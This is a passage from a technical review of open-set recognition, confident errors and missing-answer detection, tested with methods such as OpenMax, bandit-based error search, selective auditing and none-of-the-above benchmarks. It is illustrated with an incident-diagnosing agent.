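where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets how much that error counts. The definition doesn't specify how far from the data open space begins or which features to measure distance in.

### How OpenMax makes room for "unknown"

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, measured distance in the network's scores instead of in pixels. Their method, OpenMax, replaces softmax in a network that has already finished training:

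1. For each class, average the scores of the training images that the network classified correctly. This average is the centre of the class.
2. Measure how far those images lie from the centre, and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve often used for extreme values, to the largest distances (the top 20 in the main experiments). The curve turns any new distance into a probability that the image is an outlier.
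3. For a new image, measure the distance to the centre of each of the ten highest-scoring classes. Take away part of each class's score, removing more when the image is probably an outlier and less when the class ranks lower.
4. Give the total that was taken away to a new class, "unknown", and apply softmax to the longer list.
5. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

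If the centre of the dog class has scores of 12, 8 and 7.5, the raccoon lies about 12 units away. Suppose hardly any training dog is more than 6 units from the centre, so OpenMax removes 90 percent of the raccoon's dog score. This leaves 0.5 for "dog" and moves 4.5 to "unknown". If we ignore any changes to the bird and frog scores, "unknown" gets 94 percent of the probability and "dog" gets less than 2 percent.

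Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network trained to recognise 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 80,000 test images included 15,000 from other categories and 15,000 artificial images designed to fool networks. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. But Bendale and Boult expected OpenMax to miss unknown classes that differ only slightly from known ones, such as a new species of shark, because the scores would be too similar. *CUBE* (2026) describes the same difficulty with insects, since an unknown species may share wing shape, texture and colours with a known one.

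### Better classifiers are usually better detectors

By 2021, researchers had proposed many specialised methods for open-set recognition. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked whether an ordinary classifier would do as well if it were trained better. Published results on TinyImageNet, a test with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, gave them some reason to suspect it would. The AUROC, which measures how well a system tells images of known classes from images of unknown ones, was 0.576 for the specialised method OpenMax and 0.577 for plain softmax.

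One study trained classifiers on some classes, held out the rest, and compared accuracy on the known classes with AUROC for detecting the held-out ones. Across three methods and the standard small benchmarks, the correlation was 0.95. The study then tested a range of network designs on ImageNet, with 1,000 known classes and 1,000 unknown ones. The correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were not.

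Improving the classifier also improved detection. On TinyImageNet, longer training, more varied distortions of the training images and other standard techniques raised accuracy from 64 to 84 percent and AUROC from 0.70 to 0.83. The AUROC figures use the largest logit to measure familiarity. In the earlier example, the largest logit is 5 for the raccoon and 12 for the dog, a difference that softmax discards. Averaged over six benchmarks, this simple approach slightly outperformed the best specialised methods.

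Later results fit this pattern. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) compared OpenMax with two newer methods, and all three correctly handled about 69 to 74 percent of images from unknown classes. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) tested a classifier of brain recordings that was only 55 to 74 percent accurate on the seizure types it knew and had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.64 for unknown types.

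### Where stronger networks still fail

A system with a good average score can still make confident mistakes. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, looked only at unknown images that a classifier placed in a known class with at least 90 percent confidence. On photographs of aircraft, they replaced an older image network with a stronger one, DINOv2. The system then accepted and correctly named 50 percent of known aircraft, up from 10 percent, but it also accepted 87 percent of these high-confidence unknowns, up from 48 percent. Both systems used default thresholds, so part of the increase may come from a more permissive cutoff. The result doesn't contradict Vaze and colleagues, because AUROC covers all unknown images and this measure covers only those that the classifier confidently placed in a known class.

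Chen and colleagues propose checking whether the winning class has enough evidence of its own, for example whether its training images lie close to the new one. This check lowered the acceptance of high-confidence unknown aircraft to 7 percent. It also outperformed the other methods when all of them rejected the same share of known images, but that share was 70 percent, which would be too high for most uses.

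Li and colleagues think it is a mistake to detect new classes by uncertainty or distance. A classifier's uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose among the known labels, and distance measures how unusual an image's features are, but neither directly measures whether the image belongs to a new class. When they tested 14 networks with thresholds that accepted 95 percent of known images, the uncertainty methods also accepted more than 60 percent of unknown images on average. They also trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. A distance method had an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because training had not required the network to learn how cats differ from dogs.

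Training a network with an extra class for "anything else" helps only if the examples of that class are well chosen. Li and colleagues trained one with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Larger networks learn more features that can separate known from unknown images, but even with the largest one tested, no method based on its features could reduce the error to 5 percent.

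### Models that have seen almost everything

Vision-language models learn from enormous collections of images and captions, so few common objects are new to them. They classify a photograph by comparing it with the text of each label on a list the user supplies. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) showed that the missing-option problem still arises whenever the right label is not on that list.

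Six models classified 50,000 ImageNet photographs twice, once with all 1,000 labels and once with the correct label removed. When the threshold for accepting an answer was loose enough to keep 95 percent of the correct answers, only about half of the accepted answers were correct. When it was strict enough for 95 percent of accepted answers to be correct, it kept at most 11 percent of the correct ones. The figures would probably be better in real use, since the right label was missing in half of these tests. Adding more labels didn't solve the problem, because the models then confused the labels with each other more often.

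With such models, researchers also have to decide what "unknown" means. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as unknown to a model if the model finds too little similarity between an image and the concept's name. On the harder part of the paper's test, the average recognition rate was 23 percent for models released in 2021, 48 percent for 2022, 41 percent for 2023 and 52 percent for 2025. These models can fail to match an image with its name even when someone supplies the name.

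Unseen classes limit conformal prediction in the same way that unsampled answers do. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give an example in which half of all new cases belong to classes absent from the records. Prediction sets built only from recorded classes would then include the true class at most half the time. They add a "joker" label, much like "everything else", and use tests related to the Good-Turing estimate to decide when to include it.

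Here the estimate comes from counting the true causes in the engineer's records, not the agent's guesses, so it doesn't fall to zero when the agent's guesses all agree. But it measures gaps in the records, and the agent may omit a cause that appears in them many times.

### What counts as a new class

Vaze and colleagues describe a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats, then given a Poodle and a Sphynx cat. Both new animals are unknown if the classes are breeds, but neither is if the classes are dogs and cats. The training photographs fit both interpretations, so determining which animals to reject requires some assumption about which differences matter.

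An open-set benchmark defines what counts as unknown by holding some classes out of training. In the bird benchmark that Vaze and colleagues built, each class is a species, and the hardest unknown species share the most features, such as bill shape, with a known one. In their aircraft benchmark, the Airbus A330-200 and A330-300 count as different classes even though they belong to the same family.

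The choice of classes matters more than their number. Scheirer and colleagues had proposed a measure of difficulty called openness, which depends only on how many classes there are:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)).

With 1,000 known classes, increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 raises openness from 0.18 to 0.59. When Vaze and colleagues made that change on ImageNet, detection worsened by only about 0.6 points. It worsened by 5 to 6 points when they switched to unknown classes more similar to the known ones. A detector's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which classes the researchers held out.

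Anyone testing the web service agent must similarly decide whether an expired certificate and a certificate issued for the wrong domain count as one cause or two. Counting them separately makes sense if the engineer would respond differently to each.

### When the model writes its own list

Like the three-class network, the agent assigns no probability to anything outside its list. The raccoon that the network misclassifies is a kind of input absent from its training data. But when the agent fails to list an expired certificate as a possible cause, its input may look ordinary, because the resulting error messages appear in many public bug reports. A detector based on distance from the training data would then give no warning. It might also raise a false alarm over an unfamiliar log format when the real cause, a lack of memory, is at the top of the agent's list.

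OpenMax doesn't transfer either, because it needs many labelled examples of each class to calculate a centre. The agent can propose a cause that nobody has recorded, and its list of causes may change from one run to the next.

The agent also differs from the network in what it knows. No threshold or prompt can make the three-class network answer "raccoon", but the agent could probably explain certificate expiry in detail if asked. The agent's omission may therefore be easier to fix.

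Letting a model name things freely doesn't always help. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) compares how models perform when they choose from a list of classes and when they name objects in their own words, in which case a program matches each name to the closest class. On one set of images, LLaVA-OV scored 43 percent with the list and 62 percent without it, partly because it sometimes gave answers that weren't on the list when it was given one. InternVL3.5 scored 64 percent with the list and 59 percent without it.

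Rejection thresholds carry over to generated lists. The agent can score each cause separately and reject the whole list if the best score is too low. It should not divide the scores by their total first, because that would hide a low total. Using the undivided scores resembles using the largest logit instead of the softmax probability. Low scores alone are a weak signal, as Wang and Stengel-Eskin's trivia test showed, so the agent could also check the leading cause against separate evidence, as Chen and colleagues do with aircraft. For instance, if it blames the network, it can check whether the machine has dropped any connections.

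A threshold can also look effective just because a model rejects nearly everything. In *TerraIncognita*, Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues (2025) asked 12 general-purpose models to identify insects from photographs and to answer "Unknown" when unsure. The models correctly declined to name a species for 55 to 88 percent of images of rare species that they had probably never seen. But the three models that reached 88 percent named a species for at most 5 percent of the images of well-documented insects. GPT-4.1 named one for 61 percent of those images and declined for only 55 percent of the rare ones. Testers therefore need to measure how often a model rejects a list that contains the right answer.

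An engineer can also use held-out classes for such tests. She can take past incidents whose cause she knows, delete that cause from the agent's list, and see whether the agent rejects the remaining causes, much as Miller and colleagues did with image labels. This tests only whether the agent notices the gap, not whether it would have thought of the cause. The test may also be too easy, because an agent that had already proposed the deleted cause might more easily notice that one is missing. Incidents in which the agent itself omitted the true cause are more realistic but may be rare. The engineer could set the threshold with deleted causes, which are plentiful, and then check it on the incidents where the agent made the omission.

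## Unknown unknowns and the search for confident errors

In machine learning, an unknown unknown is an error that a model makes with high confidence, so its own uncertainty gives no warning. A known unknown is an error it makes with low confidence. Unlike a missing option, an unknown unknown usually concerns an answer the model could have given. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Because colour separates the two groups perfectly, the classifier may rely on colour alone and confidently label a white dog as a cat, even though "dog" is one of its two labels.

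Missing options and unknown unknowns overlap. If an expired certificate is the real cause of a failure, an agent that never considers it and is 90 percent confident in a network fault has a missing option, and its diagnosis is also an unknown unknown. But a language model can be just as certain of a wrong answer when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers of this kind and found that 9 to 43 percent came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. A search for confident errors doesn't require knowing their causes in advance, so it can also find errors caused by missing options.

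### Why reviewing the doubtful cases misses them

People can rarely check everything a model produces, so they often review only the cases in which it has low confidence. Suppose the web service agent diagnoses 1,000 incidents a month and the engineer has time to review 100. She could review the 100 least confident diagnoses, or 80 of those and 20 chosen at random from the rest.

| Agent's confidence | Diagnoses | Wrong | Errors found by reviewing the 100 least confident | Errors found by reviewing 80 of those and 20 others |
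|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100 | 40 | 40 | about 32 |
| 70% or more | 900 | 45 | 0 | about 1 |

Reviewing only doubtful cases finds about seven more errors a month than the mixed plan, but it misses all 45 confident errors, more than half of the total, however long she continues. Under the mixed plan, after a year she will have checked 240 confident diagnoses and found about 12 errors, an error rate of 5 percent with a standard error of 1.4 points. She can then estimate that she is missing roughly 45 confident errors a month.

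Confidence can be less informative than in this example. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited an on-device language model and found that its stated confidence averaged about 99 percent, so at most a tenth of its answers could have fallen below 90 percent. The AUROC for using this confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones was 0.529 on trivia and 0.519 on school mathematics, so reviewing the least confident answers would have worked little better than reviewing answers at random.

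*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 456 questions without supplying the definitions of key terms. Disagreement among ten samples, answer entropy, and stated confidence each had an AUROC of about 0.62 for detecting errors. On questions that used a common word in a new sense, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.463, slightly worse than guessing.

### Paying people to beat the machine

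In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to look for confident errors made by classifiers that keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech or adult content. Hate speech makes up less than 0.1 percent of pages. If a classifier is right about 95 percent of pages of each kind, a reviewer must read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it passed as harmless. Reviewing the pages the classifier is least sure about is quicker, but Attenberg and his colleagues say this is "exactly where we don't want to look".

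The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In early versions, every error earned the same bonus, so workers mostly sent in harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easier to find. Others submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version made the two kinds of error separate tasks and tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence:

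1. A worker enters a web address and immediately sees how the classifier labels the page.
2. If the label looks wrong, the worker submits the page, and a trusted judge decides on the true label.
3. The worker earns 1 cent for the basic task and up to 50 cents more for an error. The full bonus requires the classifier to have been almost 100 percent confident, and at 75 percent the bonus is proportionally smaller.

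The researchers compared this with a standard quality check, a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. For hate speech, 27 percent of the pages that workers submitted were errors, versus 9 percent of the sampled pages. For adult content, the figures were just over 25 percent and 16 percent. This comparison somewhat favors the workers, because they could try many pages and submit only the promising ones. The severity of the errors is better evidence. A quarter of the errors that workers found were pages the classifier had labeled harmless with 100 percent confidence, while most errors in the random sample were near misses.

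The errors also followed patterns. A new model trained on the pages the workers found could tell the offensive ones from the harmless ones fairly well, which would have been impossible if each error were unrelated to the others. It did poorly on the errors from the random sample, so the two methods were finding different weaknesses.

Later systems gave the searchers more help. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, workers see a simple rule that approximates how a model makes its confident predictions, then look for counterexamples. A person who reads "white animals are cats" will quickly think of a white dog. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) had both people and language models describe a classifier's weak areas, then generated new examples to cover them. This significantly reduced confident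 errors without lowering overall accuracy, although how well people described the weak areas depended heavily on the task.

### Searching confident predictions with a bandit algorithm

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the choice of cases to check. Their method starts with every input that a classifier assigned to a chosen class with more than 65 percent confidence. It groups inputs with similar features and confidence, and gives each group a short description. It then sends a limited number of queries to an "oracle", a person who knows the true label.

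A bandit algorithm decides where to spend them. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits: a gambler with limited coins must divide them between machines that have paid well and machines she has hardly tried. Here each group is a machine and each confident error is a payout. Leaving aside the cost of labelling, a standard version of the algorithm picks the group with the highest value of

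average payout + √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of queries so far and n is the number spent on that group. Suppose 10 queries to group A found five errors, 10 to group B found one, and 2 to group C found none. The scores are 1.29, 0.89 and 1.76, so the algorithm tries C next, because it knows so little about it. If two more queries to C find nothing, it returns to A. The researchers adapted the formula to allow for groups running out of errors as the search removes them.

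In the main tests, the query budget covered 20 percent of the confident predictions. The classifier for cats and dogs had seen only black dogs and non-black cats. The bandit search used many queries on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and few on white cats, which the classifier had learned correctly. It had the lowest regret (the shortfall from an ideal search) of all the strategies compared, including picking random cases, the least certain cases, and the cases least like the training data. It did better than the last of these even though that strategy had access to the training data and the bandit did not.

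Lakkaraju and colleagues state that their method assumes that confident errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. If either assumption fails, no search that learns from past errors will do better than a blind one.

### When a search keeps finding the same error

A search that exploits clusters can get stuck in one. In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) ran their own version of the cat and dog test and found that most of the first five errors an ideal bandit strategy discovered were striped tabbies near a cage. The bandit's reward is the same for a fifth tabby as for the first error of a new kind, so the reward doesn't favor searching elsewhere.

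They proposed rewarding coverage instead. The value of a set S of discovered errors is

U = Σ c_x · max sim(x, q),

where the sum runs over all the test cases x, c_x is the classifier's confidence in x, and the maximum is the similarity between x and the closest error q in S. A second tabby adds almost nothing, because the first already covers the cases around it. On four datasets, a search that always chose the case with the largest expected gain scored 24 to 46 percent higher than the bandit. That is partly because the bandit was designed for a different goal. The search averaged 60.9 percent of the score of one that knew in advance where every error was.

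Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, found a flaw in this measure. When they repeated the searches on 1,000 random samples of each dataset, checking the least certain cases got a higher coverage score than the coverage search, the opposite of the ranking Bansal and Weld had reported. Errors that lie near confident predictions raise the score, so a search can easily score well by finding many low-confidence errors.

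Their broader objection, which also applies to the bandit, is that a calibrated classifier that is 65 percent confident should be wrong 35 percent of the time, so finding such errors does not show that it is miscalibrated. They suggest dividing the number of errors found by the number that the confidence scores predict. Suppose the agent reports 90 percent confidence throughout but is right only 54 percent of the time, as in the example at the start. Its confidence scores predict 10 errors in 100 diagnoses, but a check would find about 46, a ratio of 4.6. On the cat and dog images, a search designed to find overconfidence had a median ratio 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit. On two of the other datasets, where the overconfidence lay just above the 65 percent threshold, all the methods did about equally well.

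### Models that search for other models' errors

Language models can now write test cases as well as choose them. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, searched 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs for facts that eight models got wrong. At each step, GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions about 40 paragraphs. The next 40 came from paragraphs similar to those on which the tested model had failed more than half of the questions. Twenty steps produced 20,000 questions, which cost about $30 per model to write. With equal numbers of questions, the models' error rate averaged 38 percent, compared with 30 percent under an earlier automated method. When the researchers chose paragraphs at random instead, the error rate barely rose from step to step.

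Following similarity risks the tabby problem again, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on where the search begins. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing its search between new topics and variations on questions that a model has already failed, using a score much like the bandit's to choose between them. The question-writing model can run code and search the web to find the right answer, and the method also groups failures by the kind of mistake as well as the topic. In one comparison of four models, it found 10 to 19 clusters of failures per model, while existing benchmarks found 2 to 6. The most expensive test cases averaged just under 10 cents each.

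Finding many failures still trades off against finding varied ones. *ProbeLLM*'s question writers had to aim for both. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) reports that random sampling can produce varied tests but often finds fewer failures.

Neither Song and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues recorded how confident the tested models were, so their totals mix known and unknown unknowns. An engineer could add a confidence score to each failure and keep those with high scores, or use a second model to pick out suspicious answers, as Tan and colleagues did with consistent errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability a second model assigns to an answer's words. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even among the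 5 percent of answers about which models were least uncertain, disagreement with other models was significantly higher for the wrong answers.

But the second model may make the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that, on 46 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answers as two of three Claude models significantly more often than expected by chance. Both companies' models tended to be confident in these answers, though a few may have been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

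Asking a model to search for its own errors lowers its confidence but doesn't make it much better at telling its successes from its failures. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had coding agents look for bugs before estimating whether their work had succeeded. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT agent and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude agent. But the AUROC for distinguishing successes from failures was only 0.55 for the GPT agent and 0.64 for the Claude agent.

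### Auditing confident answers at random

Random audits estimate how often a model is confidently wrong, without requiring anyone to guess where the errors are. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) used 200 human labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on a large multiple-choice test. Sampling each confidence band in proportion to its size gave estimates with a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. Sampling equally from every band raised the error to 4.6 points because it used too many labels on bands that held few answers.

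*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines random audits with the review of doubtful cases. Its simplest method audits every decision below a confidence threshold and spot-checks the rest with a fixed probability, γ. Suppose the engineer spot-checks 5 percent of confident diagnoses and is willing to let 10 percent of all errors escape. Each error she finds in a spot check represents about 20 that she would have found by checking everything. With a step size η of 0.01, that error raises the threshold by 17 percentage points, while an error below the threshold lowers it by 0.1 points.

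They prove that the expected share of errors that escape differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n,

where n is the expected number of errors. This holds however poor the confidence scores are. In the engineer's case, the margin is 1.2 percentage points after 10,000 errors, but at 85 errors a month she would wait almost ten years for that many. The guarantee therefore suits systems that make decisions in large volumes.

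Auditing also takes more work when confidence scores are poor. If errors are equally common at every level of confidence, the engineer must audit about 90 percent of the diagnoses to miss only 10 percent of the errors. The scores were much better when the researchers used GPT-5.4 to screen other models' responses to harmful requests. On one benchmark, its average confidence that a response was safe was 0.83 for safe responses and 0.05 for unsafe ones, and the share of missed errors stayed close to the target. On another, which included requests disguised to fool automated judges, two of the three methods missed slightly more errors than the target allowed.

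### Using these methods to find missing options

The engineer could borrow the payment rule from *Beat the Machine*. She could ask colleagues who run other systems for past incidents they expect the agent to misdiagnose, and reward them most when the agent is confident and wrong. Someone whose own service failed because of an expired certificate would probably suggest that incident. Once she knows the true cause of an incident, she can check the agent's samples to see whether generation or selection failed.

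Automated searches should work when incidents with the same missing cause look alike. Expired certificates tend to leave failed handshakes in the logs, so finding one misdiagnosed incident of this kind would lead the bandit to others. If a cause occurs only once, there is no cluster to follow, so random audits are the better tool.

All of these methods need someone who recognises the right answer. That is easy with cats and dogs, because the oracle only has to choose between two labels. An engineer reviewing the diagnosis of a network fault may have to think of the certificate herself. If she doesn't, she may approve the wrong diagnosis and record it as a success. Gibbs and colleagues assume that the auditor is always right, and their guarantee doesn't hold without that assumption. If the engineer noticed only one in five of the agent's confident errors, she would estimate an error rate of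 1 percent when the true rate was 5 percent.

Judging a diagnosis by its results can help her avoid some of this. If she replaces the network card and the service still fails, she knows the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, even if she has no better one.

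## Whether language models notice that the answer is not on the list

An engineer would have less to audit if the agent could tell when its list lacks the right answer. Researchers test for this ability by deleting the correct choice from a multiple-choice question, much as Miller and colleagues tested image models. The model should reject the remaining choices and, if possible, supply the missing one. For example, if it is asked for 7 × 8 and offered 48, 54 and 63, it should reply that the answer is 56 and isn't listed.

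The false-answer rate is the share of questions with no correct choice that a model answers anyway, and the false-abstention rate is the share of questions with a correct choice that it declines to answer. Testers need both rates, as the insect photographs showed.

Deleting the marked answer sometimes leaves another correct one on the list. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, describe a question about the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The marked answer is 1:4, but 15:60 is also a choice. They dropped 119 of 1,237 mathematics questions because of problems like this or doubtful answer keys.

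### When "none of the above" is the right choice

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct choice in each question with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. They tested 28 models on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and accuracy fell by roughly 30 to 50 percent. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 90.8 to 65.7 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1 to 60.3 percent.

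The accuracy of a version of the small Llama 3 8B model fell from 63.2 to 28.5 percent when the phrase replaced the correct choice, barely above the 25 percent it would get by guessing among four choices. The same model scored 64.1 percent when the phrase replaced a wrong choice. The extra wording therefore didn't lower accuracy by itself, but the model seldom picked the phrase when it was right.

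Accuracy dropped by a fifth or less in college and high school mathematics and by around half or more in business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model solving a mathematics problem calculates an answer first and can then find that no choice matches it. In business ethics, it has to compare the choices with each other, and one of them will always rank highest.

After training on pairs of right and wrong responses to such questions, the Llama model scored 57.7 percent when "none of the above" was the right answer, about double its earlier score. But its accuracy fell from 64.1 to 54.7 percent when "none of the above" was a wrong answer, so some of the gain probably came from choosing that option more often.

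### Medical questions with the answer removed

In medicine, premature closure means settling on a diagnosis too early. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) measured a version of it with 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. They deleted the correct choice from half of the questions and mixed these with the rest. They prompted five models to pick the best answer or abstain if no choice was appropriate. In a second "safety" prompt, they added that a model must abstain unless it was highly confident that one choice was clearly correct.

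| Model | False-answer rate, ordinary prompt | False-answer rate, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

Results were nearly the same on AfriMed-QA, a set of questions from African medical schools, where the rates under the ordinary prompt ranged from 53 to 82 percent. Grok 3 improved most under the safety prompt but got fewer of the intact questions right. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on average.

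These rates include questions that a model would have got wrong even with the full list, but all five models did well on the intact questions, so ignorance can't explain most of the false answers. Some medical questions ask for the best next step, and deleting it may leave another that a doctor could defend. That would make some false answers less serious than the count implies.

### Answer pooling

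*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes existing tests harder by merging the choices of several questions. In its main example, a model reads a long article and five questions about it, with the four choices for each question shuffled into one list of 20. The model must match every question to its answer, using each choice at most once. Random guessing gets all five right about once in 1,000 tries when the questions are separate (4^5 = 1,024), but about once in 1.9 million with the pooled list (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16).

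Pooling shows how much a model relies on eliminating bad choices. With every answer still on the list, pooling lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy only from 96 to 92 percent, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 70 to 47. Accuracy recovered fully when the researchers replaced the wrong choices with answers to unrelated questions, so the length of the list did not cause the drop. A model that works by elimination may have no answer of its own to look for, and therefore no way to notice that the answer is missing.

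Eltahir and colleagues tested this directly by deleting the correct answers to two of the five questions and telling models to write "none" where no choice was right. They also asked the same questions one at a time, either allowing "none" in the instructions or listing it as a choice. The table shows results for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Accuracy where the answer remained, pooled | False answers, pooled | False answers, "none" in instructions | False answers, "none" printed | False abstentions, pooled | False abstentions, "none" printed |
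|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 17% | 12% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75% | 28% | 17% | 12% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 5% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 99% | 78% | 52% | 0% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55% | 88% | 57% | 44% | 3% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 100% | 98% | 46% | 0% | 19% |

Across the eleven models, the false-answer rate ranged from 0.17 to 1.00 with the pooled list and from 0.10 to 0.56 with a printed "none". Accuracy predicted this rate poorly. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were almost equally accurate, but Flash-Lite gave two and a half times as many false answers.

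The printed choice also raised the false-abstention rate of ten of the eleven models. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the right answer is missing. If the answer were missing from 5 questions in 100, then at the rates in the table, switching from the pooled list to a printed "none" would prevent about 3 false answers by Qwen3-8B but make it decline about 18 questions that had a correct choice. It would have got some of those 18 wrong anyway. If the answer were missing from 50 of the 100, the printed choice would prevent 27 false answers and cause about 9 false abstentions.

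Eltahir and colleagues switched off extended reasoning wherever they could. They ran the gpt-oss models, whose reasoning can't be turned off, at the lowest setting. The results therefore show how models answer with little or no extended reasoning, and the same models might do better with more.

### Does reasoning help?

Kim and Jung tested models with reasoning turned on. They took mathematics questions with ten choices, removed the correct choice, and told the models to abstain if none of the remaining choices was correct. They looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts with the full list, which largely rules out ignorance as the cause of its errors. GPT-5 still chose a wrong answer on 10 percent of these questions, Gemini 3 Flash on 9 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19 percent. The OpenAI and Google models ran at low reasoning effort and Claude at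 medium, and all three companies now have stronger models, so current systems may do better.

Mathematics is also the most favourable subject. On a smaller test covering many subjects, GPT-5 mini gave false answers to 42 percent of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with 13 percent in mathematics. The tests differed in other ways, including the number of choices, but the gap fits what Tam and colleagues found.

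Models can notice a missing answer much more often when they write out their reasoning. On questions it had reliably solved, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a false-answer rate of 70 percent when Kim and Jung asked for an immediate answer, and 14 percent when it explained its reasoning first. *When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in questions about videos. When "none of the above" was on the list, asking Qwen3-VL to check each choice against the video raised the share of missing answers it detected from 17 to 48 percent.

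More reasoning doesn't always help. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested agents on requests to fix bugs that did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5 percent of cases at the lowest reasoning effort and 65.8 percent at the highest, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that small reasoning models had more trouble declining questions that lacked necessary information than versions trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning models also wrote long chains of reasoning about these questions. Neither test involved a deleted choice, but both suggest that a model can reason at length without questioning the task. Reasoning seems to help most when it produces an answer that the model can compare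 with the list.

### Do these tests measure obedience to a format?

Multiple-choice questions on exams almost always include the right answer, so a list of choices implies that one of them is correct. A model that picks the closest choice may have noticed that the right answer was missing and followed the convention anyway.

Kim and Jung's transcripts contain clear examples of a model noticing that the answer is missing and choosing an option anyway. GPT-5 mini calculated that a series adds up to about 1.582, found no such choice, and picked 1.618 as the closest. On another question, it wrote that the answer was 3 and that 3 was not on the list. It then guessed that the question's author had meant a related problem whose answer is 6, and picked 6.

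The scoring rule makes such guesses less foolish than they look. A correct choice earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1, and abstaining scored 0. If p is the chance that the examiner accepts a choice, picking it pays on average when

4p − (1 − p) > 0,

which means when p is above 20 percent. A model that thought there was a 30 percent chance that the examiner wanted 6 would gain by picking it. But the prompt also said to abstain if no choice was correct, and the model had just worked out that none was. Nor did models seem to weigh the points carefully. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points moves the threshold from 11 to 33 percent, yet false-answer rates hardly changed.

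Models respond much more to the wording of the prompt. When the prompt gave only the scoring rule, Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong answer on 31 percent of the questions it had reliably solved. Telling it to abstain if no choice was correct cut this to 9 percent. In Wang and colleagues' video tests, models almost never pointed out a missing answer unless the prompt raised the possibility. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 1 percent of the time without a hint and 61 percent of the time with "none of the above" on the list. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that adding an option to abstain generally made models less certain about medical questions. Deleting key facts from the questions had a much smaller effect.

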